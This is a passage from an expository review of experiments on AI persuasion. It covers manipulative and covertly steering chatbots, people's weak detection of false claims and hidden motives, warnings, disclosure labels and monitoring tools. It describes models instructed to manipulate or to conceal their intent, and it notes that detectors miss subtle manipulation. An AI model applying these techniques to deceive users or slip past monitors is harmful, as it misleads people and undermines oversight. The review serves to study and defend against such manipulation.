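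The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The average number of accurate claims explained 75%. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

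Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the AI had to reply slowly and briefly, participants rated it about 12 points lower out of 100 both for making strong arguments and for teaching them something. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the AI more human-like.

This is good evidence that the AI's lead came from how much it could write, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people. The restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together, and the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation among group averages. More claims might persuade because each one adds a little, because at least one is more likely to suit the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations.

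The AI's lead may also depend on typing. A reply of 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, far slower than speech. The chat software stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. In a spoken conversation the human would be faster, and the AI couldn't deliver 294 words in a second. Human persuaders might also do better with listeners who already know and trust them, but everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger.

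### Donations and lasting effects

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured donations, because participants can change a rating without giving anything up. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

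The difference is large, though the sum is small. It is also little evidence of how much sheer volume matters, because the researchers had instructed the AI to focus on what an individual donation achieves. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for giving. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

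In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. 2,782 people from the policy experiments gave new ratings, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4, within chance |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained. In their earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the fading seems to happen early. By 4.5 months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

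Some of the effect lasted for months, which probably wouldn't have happened if participants had merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But the lasting effect of a single conversation is small, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it.

### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

Only a year earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. An older review, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang), covered 121 experiments on AI communicators such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, and also found AI and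 humans about equally persuasive.

The change must be due to more skilful AI opponents rather than weaker humans, since the humans in the 2026 experiments included champions. Three overlapping differences probably matter.

Five of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares model generations more directly. It reports that newer models moved opinions on immigration and the minimum wage further than real campaign advertisements did, whereas earlier work had found the effects of older models indistinguishable from those of advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect of the four models and Grok 4 the smallest.

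In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message. After adjusting for model and topic, Hölbling and colleagues found this format much less favourable to AI than conversation. This evidence is weak because the analysis estimates six parameters from 12 data points, and it also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. Hackenburg and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared the two formats within the same experiments. They found that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

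Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies on 22 May 2025, before the first of the expert experiments began that October. When they added studies in order of year, AI was slightly less persuasive than humans at first and then equally persuasive. They caution that this change could reflect the studies' move towards conversation as much as better models.

Tadepalli explains the change in much the same way, while doubting that success in experiments carries over to the real world.

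### Manipulating more without persuading more

In the experiments so far, the AI persuaded mainly by supplying information. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, and others to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

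The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how well it persuaded. To measure the manipulation, they had another AI search the public policy conversations for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and turning the listener against another group.

| Public policy | Replies containing a manipulative technique | Participants on the other side who switched |
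|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 49% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 46% |
| Slanted cards | Not applicable | 31% |

The version told to manipulate used these techniques more than three times as often, but the difference between 49% and 46% could be due to chance. Across all three subjects, the researchers compared the two versions on 12 outcomes, including whether people signed a petition or gave up part of a bonus. The version told to manipulate did significantly better on three, one in finance and two in health. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether more frequent manipulation explains those three results.

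Some techniques may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller shifts towards the model's side, while attacking other groups and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with larger ones. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when a listener was already resisting.

The results also varied by subject and country. The AI was most effective in finance, where both versions roughly tripled the odds that someone would switch investments compared with the cards. In health, the version with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive on health, and the health cards were unusually persuasive. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so a test in one country doesn't reliably predict the results in another.

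The policy result is awkward for detection. A filter that looked for these eight techniques would flag the openly manipulative version far more often, but it would pass more than 90% of the replies from the other version, which changed nearly as many minds.

### How fast persuasion grows

None of these experiments tested successive models over several years on the same issues and the same kind of audience. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to measuring growth in persuasiveness, and its results differ by the source of improvement.

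Persuasiveness grows steadily but slowly from size alone. It rises 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in computation, so raising the effect from 10 points to 15 would take more than a thousand times as much computation. Post-training can work much faster. The two versions of GPT-4o were released less than eight months apart and differed by 3.5 points. This is only one pair of models, but larger models released around the same time were also less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o. How quickly AI becomes more persuasive therefore depends heavily on what developers train for, which is hard to forecast from computing power.

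AI's persuasive lead over humans is a poor guide to future growth, because so much of it comes from speed and length. An AI that already answers in under a second can't gain much by answering faster. Making more claims should help, but with diminishing returns, since persuasion in the 2026 experiments rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would take about 114 claims, or nearly 6,000 words at the AI's usual density. Better post-training might still teach AI to make more persuasive claims rather than more of them.

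Making more claims also leaves the listener less time to check each one. In a typical 14-minute conversation, 37 claims works out to one every 23 seconds, and in that time the listener also has to read the rest of the message and write a reply. This may help explain why participants in these conversations could barely tell when claims were false.

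## Experiments on whether people notice misleading AI

A listener who can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes might still sense that some of them are false, or that the speaker has a hidden motive. Psychologists measured how well people catch liars long before chatbots existed, and their results give a baseline for experiments with AI.

### The human baseline

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, some people make true and false statements, and strangers label each one a lie or a truth. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 54%, recognising 61% of the truths and only 47% of the lies.

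If one statement in ten were a lie, judges this accurate would label about 40 of every 100 statements as lies, but only about five of those 40 would be lies. A statement they labeled a lie would have a 12% chance of being one, compared with 10% for statements overall.

Practice doesn't seem to make people much better at spotting lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports Bond and DePaulo's average accuracy figures as 54.5% for people whose jobs should have taught them to spot lies, such as police officers and judges, and 53.3% for novices. There may be no gifted lie-spotters either. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual scores, in which the best was about 75%, no higher than luck alone could produce among so many people. If 1,000 people each guessed whether 20 statements were true, about six of them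 would get at least 16 right.

*In their own words*, an article on fraud victims, explains that this is partly because people assume others are honest until they notice a cue that makes them suspicious. This is sensible, since most people tell the truth most of the time, but the cues people look for are poor. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype of the liar as someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact. They also found that people look deceptive when they badly want to be believed, so an honest person under pressure can resemble a liar.

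Readers can't check a chatbot for averted eyes or signs of strain. Those cues are unreliable, but without them readers may not become suspicious at all. They have only the content to judge, which helps only if they know something about the subject. That may be why people can tell true news headlines from false ones much better than they can tell whether a stranger is lying, since a false headline often conflicts with something they already know.

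The 54% baseline is limited to quick judgements of strangers. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges had training, lie-detecting equipment or any acquaintance with the speaker, and many of the lies were trivial. Outside the laboratory, people can also look things up or ask a friend. But someone chatting with an unfamiliar AI is in roughly the same position as a person judging a stranger.

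### False claims in conversation

In the 2026 experiments that pitted AI against expert humans, participants also rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and an automated fact-checker rated the accuracy of the partner's claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the two ratings, so differences in inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion.

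The measure is imperfect because participants rated the partner as a whole. Someone who doubted one statistic out of 37 claims might still have called the partner honest. A single rating is also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But there was plenty of inaccuracy to notice, because some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders, though others were more accurate.

Two further results make it harder to believe that participants noticed the falsehoods but were too polite to say so. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. If participants had quietly discounted the false claims, those claims should have persuaded them less. These are correlations, since the claims were not randomly assigned, but all three results suggest that participants did not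 notice the falsehoods.

Whether listeners discount false claims matters more than the size of the persuasive effect. If they do, a large effect could even be good, because advocates with the facts on their side would gain the most from AI. If they don't, AI helps a false case about as much as a true one. The effect of one conversation also mostly fades within months, but a listener who can't recognise false claims is still vulnerable in the next conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if audiences can't screen out false claims, responsibility for keeping persuasive AI accurate falls mainly to its developers and those who deploy it.

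None of this tests whether people can recognise deliberate deception. A model may have got a figure wrong without being told to mislead, and its tone need not differ from when it gets one right.

### Hidden motives in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tests whether shoppers consider what a chatbot is trying to sell them, which they can do even when they can't check its facts. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalogue and chose one book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

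Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which products. Each participant's detection score was the percentage of the products they named that were sponsored. Someone who named two products and was right about one scored 50%, and someone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
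|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but a persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose one, compared with search. Even in the group given a warning and labels, the average score was only 35.1%. Persuasion fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

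The scores are low mainly because few people became suspicious. Without labels, 22.3% of participants reported any steering by the persuasive chatbot, and 14.6% did when it was told to hide its intent. Those who noticed were usually right about the products, with average scores of 80.1% and 68.0% respectively. This fits the older research, in which people presume honesty until something makes them doubt it.

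Some of the suspicion was probably guesswork. The published scores imply that roughly one in eight participants said the search engine had steered them, and the products they named were sponsored only 24.4% of the time, close to chance. Participants therefore suspected the hidden persuasion only slightly more often than an ordinary list of search results, though it shifted many more choices.

Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's advantage over search from 38.8 points to 18.3, so a seller using these models had to give up about half the influence to avoid some of the suspicion. The experiment used only models of roughly the same age, so it cannot show whether newer models could keep more of their influence while staying hidden.

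### After the reveal

The researchers also tested whether participants stood by their choices by letting them keep their book or swap it for $1. About a third kept it. The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their mind. The share fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop could be due to chance.

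Participants who had seen warnings and labels changed their minds as much as the others did, though they learned the least from the reveal. Perhaps some had seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

The steering may have done harm even though most keepers still wanted their book. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the rest, whereas a real seller might push whatever has the highest margin. Participants also couldn't exchange their book for a different one, so the experiment shows only that few of them came to value their book at less than a dollar.

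### Arguing back

People can also test a persuader by objecting and seeing how well it answers. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people did this less when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a person and others knew it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

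People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as fixed, or said it couldn't really hold an opinion. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Defending a view also brings to mind more reasons for holding it, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

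Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. In the third, participants read a message they couldn't answer, and Tomaino reports that the AI label gave no advantage.

Other experiments with the same basic design have had mixed results on whether labelling a chatbot as an AI matters. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a chatbot argued against the unfounded beliefs of 955 people, and it made no significant difference whether they thought it was an AI or a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to help reduce belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19, but found the opposite. Compared with a control group,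 confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who believed they were talking to a person. People who knew they were talking to an AI counterargued slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who had been told their partner was human but doubted it. Those people may have been more suspicious in general, in which case excluding them would make the human label look better than it was, though they resembled the others in age, education and initial belief. The subject matter is a more likely reason for the conflict. Few people feel strongly about when to exercise, but someone who believes a theory about a pandemic may care a lot about it, and participants in this experiment saw the AI as less neutral than a person. Reduced arguing may therefore be common in casual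 conversation but disappear on the subjects people care about most.

Knowing that one is talking to an AI is different from knowing that one is being misled. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates in which about 75% of people who faced GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Those who thought their opponent was an AI shifted their opinions more. It is unclear which came first, since people may have decided that their opponent was an AI after finding it convincing.

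Arguing back isn't a reliable defence either. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged a language model's advice on a business case to check it. The more they challenged it, the more strongly the model defended its original answer. Challenging an answer exposes an error only if the reply is honest or the person can see what is wrong with it.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human, so the label can't explain much of AI's lead over human experts. The researchers suggest that AI's long, rapid messages left participants less opportunity to evaluate and dispute its claims. However, opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade faster, and AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'.

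### A low level, with no measure of growth

These studies show that unaided people notice little today. None of them repeats the same detection task with successive generations of models, so they can't show whether people noticed more two years ago. The separate results don't form a trend either, because a score of 54% for spotting lies, a correlation of 0.05 and a detection score of 17.9% come from different tasks on different scales.

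The expert experiments come closest to a proper test, because their persuaders included both ChatGPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. But the published recognition results pool all the models. A proper test would report results for older and newer models separately. It would also include honest models, so that researchers could count false accusations.

Such a test might find only a small decline, because detection is already close to chance. A judge who scores 54% can lose only four points to a more skilful liar before they are guessing. If the gap widens further in these settings, most of the change would have to come from better persuasion. Detection could fall further where people still notice some manipulation, as when about a fifth of shoppers noticed a chatbot pushing books on them.

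People could also improve as they get used to chatbots, but everyday use provides little of the feedback they would need. According to Bond and DePaulo, the psychologist Paul Ekman gave lack of feedback as one reason people are so poor at catching lies. The shoppers learned which books the chatbot had promoted only because the researchers told them, which a real shop would have no reason to do.

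## Experiments on helping people with warnings, AI assistants and AI critiques

People who talk to a persuasive AI rarely notice its errors or motives without help. That help can range from a paragraph of warning before the chat to a second AI that comments on what the first one says.

### A short warning

Orchinik and Rand tested a one-paragraph warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 tried to change participants' opinions on housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 did the same on one of 15 political questions in the second. Some participants first read that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

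People who read the warning changed their opinions 48.1% less than those who didn't (95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%), a pooled reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The warning had no detectable effect on general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100.

In the second experiment, a third group also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. But each group had only about 400 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the extra detail.

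The warning may have removed more than 48% of the chatbot's persuasive effect. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has persuaded them. No group had an unrelated chat to measure this shift, so some of the change among unwarned participants may not have been persuasion.

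### Knowing the source and knowing the intent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared that kind of label with a disclosure of intent. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults in three groups discussed a policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, which behaved identically in each group.

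| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed even though 97.8% of people remembered it afterwards. It may have failed because it told them nothing new. In every group, at least 98% of participants said they had been talking to an AI.

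That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail when they give people new information. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy. Only 31% of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, while nearly 95% of those who saw an AI label believed the label. The messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that effect by just 0.1 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0).

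Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views moved.

A listener can know who is speaking without knowing what the speaker wants. A bank customer who knows she is chatting with an AI may still treat it as a neutral source of information. If she learns that the bank told it to sell a particular loan, she has a reason to wonder what it left out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants seem to have reacted this way. Those who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

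The disclosure apparently has to be explicit. All three groups knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, yet those who didn't see the instructions still shifted their views by about 13 points. The disclosure also has to be true. The researchers quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the one to hide its goal, which a dishonest campaign probably wouldn't do. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty, but someone other than the persuader has to show it.

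Warnings worked much less well in the bookshop experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the chatbot raised the share of shoppers who chose a promoted book to 41 points above chance when they weren't warned, and the warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about a seventh of that influence. The published standard errors suggest that the true reduction was at most about 12 points, or less than a third. This may be because shoppers choosing a novel have no opinion to defend and little to lose by taking the promoted one.

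### Resistance without discernment

Warnings clearly make people more resistant to persuasion, but every chatbot in these experiments was instructed to argue for one side, so the results don't show whether warnings help people distinguish honest advice from misleading advice. Testing that would require four groups, with an honest or a misleading chatbot and with or without a warning. Suppose each chatbot moves unwarned people by 10 points. If both chatbots move warned people by 5 points, the warning has reduced the influence of good advice as much as bad. If the honest chatbot moves them by 9 points and the misleading one by 5, the warning has helped them distinguish between the two.

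Orchinik and Rand take the stable trust ratings as a sign that their warning was at least partly targeted. This is weak evidence because someone can report the same trust in AI overall while discounting everything a particular chatbot tells them.

Experiments on ordinary AI advice, which may be right or wrong, come closer to the proper test. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and implying the answer without stating it. These aids reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly trusting or distrusting the model.

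The kind of help matters too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. A source lets readers check an answer against something other than the model's own text.

*Just the facts* had a more hopeful result, in a study where 1,297 people discussed conspiracy beliefs with GPT-4. The conversations weakened those beliefs even when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds. The conversations failed only when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence. People may therefore overlook a persuader's motive when the evidence is good. But the AI was debunking false beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show whether well-presented false evidence would also persuade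 people who had been told the AI's aim.

Warnings also do little to close a growing gap. They roughly halved persuasion by GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5, and disclosure did the same for GPT-5.6 Terra. If the effect on unwarned listeners doubled from 10 points to 20 and warnings still halved it, warned listeners would move 10 points, as far as unwarned listeners did before the increase. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to disclosures and stop reacting to them.

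### Assistants that watch the conversation

A tool that monitors the chat can respond to what the AI writes. In 2026, researchers tested two such tools, AI Watchdog and DISARM, on people.

| | AI Watchdog | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 150, in five groups of 30 | 488, in two groups |
| What the tool reads | The text of the chat | The manipulator's own plan |
| What the user sees | A cartoon dog that barks, the suspected tactic and a question | Tags on replies, explanations and a summary |
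| Recognition | No detectable change | Users rated the advice 5.6 out of 7 for bias, against 4.3 without the tool |
| Influence | Users followed 53.7% of manipulative recommendations, against 71.7% | Beliefs moved 3.3 points, against 15.3 |
| False alarms | About 4 in every 18 ordinary replies | Not measured |

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), participants planned a week in Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot was scripted to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring a brand, in 10 of its 28 replies. At one point it warmly praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the participants without the warning tool chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got warnings they could dismiss.

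The researchers also tried making people write a reply to each warning, and briefing people before the chat instead of warning them during it. These groups followed 59% to 63% of the manipulative recommendations, and the differences from the unassisted group could have been due to chance. Groups of 30 are too small to rank the versions, so the result doesn't show that requiring a reply is worse than letting people dismiss the warning.

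The warnings changed what people did without making them more aware of manipulation. Four in five participants across the study flagged none of the manipulative replies, though this may mean little for people with the warning tool, who had no need to flag what it had already flagged. But the group that did best had seen about 13 warnings each, and afterwards they rated manipulation as no more present than the unassisted group did. Perhaps they took the warnings as a reason to pause over a choice, not as a sign that the chatbot was manipulating them. The bookshop labels had roughly the opposite result, since shoppers recognised more of the promoted books but mostly kept choosing them.

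For each person in the best group, the dog missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 manipulative replies and barked at 4.1 of the 18 ordinary ones. Human coders found a manipulative tactic in only 2% of the ordinary replies they checked, so most of those alarms were false. About two-thirds of all alarms were correct, but only because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If 1 reply in 100 were manipulative, about 4% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct.

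Those false alarms may even have contributed to the tool's success. A tool that flags almost half of all replies could make people wary of every recommendation, including the good ones. The researchers measured compliance only after manipulative replies, so they can't tell whether people recognized the manipulation or had become wary of recommendations in general.

DISARM, the tool tested in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), had much more information about the manipulator. Participants sought advice from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers instructed the model to steer them towards a harmful view, for example in favour of risky investments. Before each reply, the model recorded which tactic it would use and the hidden motive behind it, and DISARM read this plan. After the third reply, DISARM told users that the chatbot could be manipulative, and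 from then on it tagged each manipulative reply. Users could click to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be working on them and the motive behind it.

People's beliefs moved 78% less with the tool than without it. However, only 4.6% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance. General trust in AI fell in both groups after participants learned what the chatbot had been doing.

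A real manipulator won't reveal its plan, so Smith and colleagues tried having a language model label the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. Text alone was probably enough for AI Watchdog because its chatbot used blatant tactics, such as claiming to remember the smell of bread. Two people labelling those replies agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.78.

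DISARM therefore suggests how much a near-perfect detector could help if one existed. But it can't isolate the effect of accurate tags, because no group saw only the opening notice, or tags on randomly chosen replies. In other experiments a plain warning roughly halves persuasion, so much of the 78% may come from the notice. No participant talked to an honest adviser, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have used the tags to tell good advice from bad.

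### Training a detector against a deceiver

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building a detector by training it against an AI that tries to deceive people:

1. A persuader model learns to convince people of both true and false claims.
2. An analyst model studies the cases in which people came to believe something false, and describes the techniques in terms a person can check.
3. A detector model learns to spot those techniques and warn people about them.
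4. The persuader trains again, this time on people who have the detector, so it has to find new techniques.

This would avoid the labelling problem that caused DISARM's text classifier to fail, because researchers would know whether the claim was false and wouldn't have to agree on whether a reply was manipulative. The method also aims at discernment. Some ways of arguing, such as pointing to evidence that the listener can verify, help a true claim much more than a false one. A detector that learned to credit these would reward the persuader for using them whenever it was arguing for the truth. If developers repeated the process with each new generation of models, the detector would be trained against a persuader as capable as the ones people were about to encounter.

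The process also produces a tested catalogue of ways to fool people and a model that is good at using them. Fraudsters could exploit both long before most people had the detector. The training also requires questions with known answers, but people will most need protection on questions that nobody can yet settle, where an AI may mislead in other ways.

### AI critiques of AI work

People who check an AI's work, such as code or an answer to a technical question, can get similar help. In 2022, OpenAI researchers proposed self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own output to a human evaluator. In 2024, OpenAI trained AI critics to find bugs in code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), evaluators preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person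 working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone.

Recent results on whether AI help leads people to the right verdict are less encouraging than the results on whether people prefer a critique. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks in six domains. People and AI made different mistakes, so combining their judgements could in principle have beaten either alone. But with the kinds of AI assistance that the researchers tried, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

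A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose an AI judges 100 answers and gets 80 right. A person working alone gets 58 of those 80 right, plus 12 of the 20 the AI gets wrong, for a total of 70. With the AI's advice, the person gets 75 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, for a total of 81. The person is more accurate overall but corrects half as many of the AI's mistakes, which an overseer is supposed to catch.

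Even experts who notice a mistake may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts reviewed the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

### When help entrenches an error

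*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that AI advice can entrench a mistake. In its first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right. They got 55% of the answers right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

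Each participant faced one question on which the model had originally given the wrong answer. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that unaided questioning may catch fewer errors as models improve, because a more capable or deliberately deceptive model could give consistent wrong answers.

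The second study gave people far more time. Its 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, or some 16 hours in all. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. Experts had confirmed that, wherever the answer was wrong, at least one item on the list pointed in a useful direction. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

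These were weak models by today's standards, and a current one might suggest better checks. But the freelancers also struggled because they had seen the AI's answer before they began, and people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results. They concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

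One remedy is for the assistant to argue both sides. In the first study, half the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before talking to it. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer, and they were more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't see both arguments, but this difference was not significant.

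Presenting both sides has a drawback when the AI is usually right, because people always see an argument for the wrong answer too. Participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, mainly because they were less sure of answers that were mostly correct. That may be acceptable where missing an error is much worse than doubting a correct answer. Debate extends this approach by letting each side attack the other's argument.

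## Tests of AI models as detectors of deception and manipulation

An AI assistant that warns people about manipulation can look for it in the text alone or in the internal activity of the model that wrote the text. Reading the text works whether a person or a model wrote it, but a fluent half-truth may contain few signs that it is misleading. The model's internal activity may reveal more, but few people have access to it.

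### How researchers build a benchmark

To score a detector, researchers need a benchmark, which is a collection of texts with a correct label for each. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, built one called ReaMent from transcripts of unscripted conversations in web videos:

1. They drew 102,000 short dialogues at random.
2. Because manipulation is rare in ordinary talk, they used a language model and a list of typical phrases to find likely cases. With some randomly chosen dialogues added, they had 9,401 candidates.
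3. Three trained annotators read each dialogue and marked whether it contained manipulation.
4. The researchers dropped low-quality labels and kept 5,000 dialogues, including 3,355 on which all three annotators agreed.

The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so Gao and colleagues tested models on the dialogues that all annotators labeled the same way. These dialogues have more reliable labels but leave out the hardest cases. About 70% of them are manipulative, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would be right about 70% of the time.

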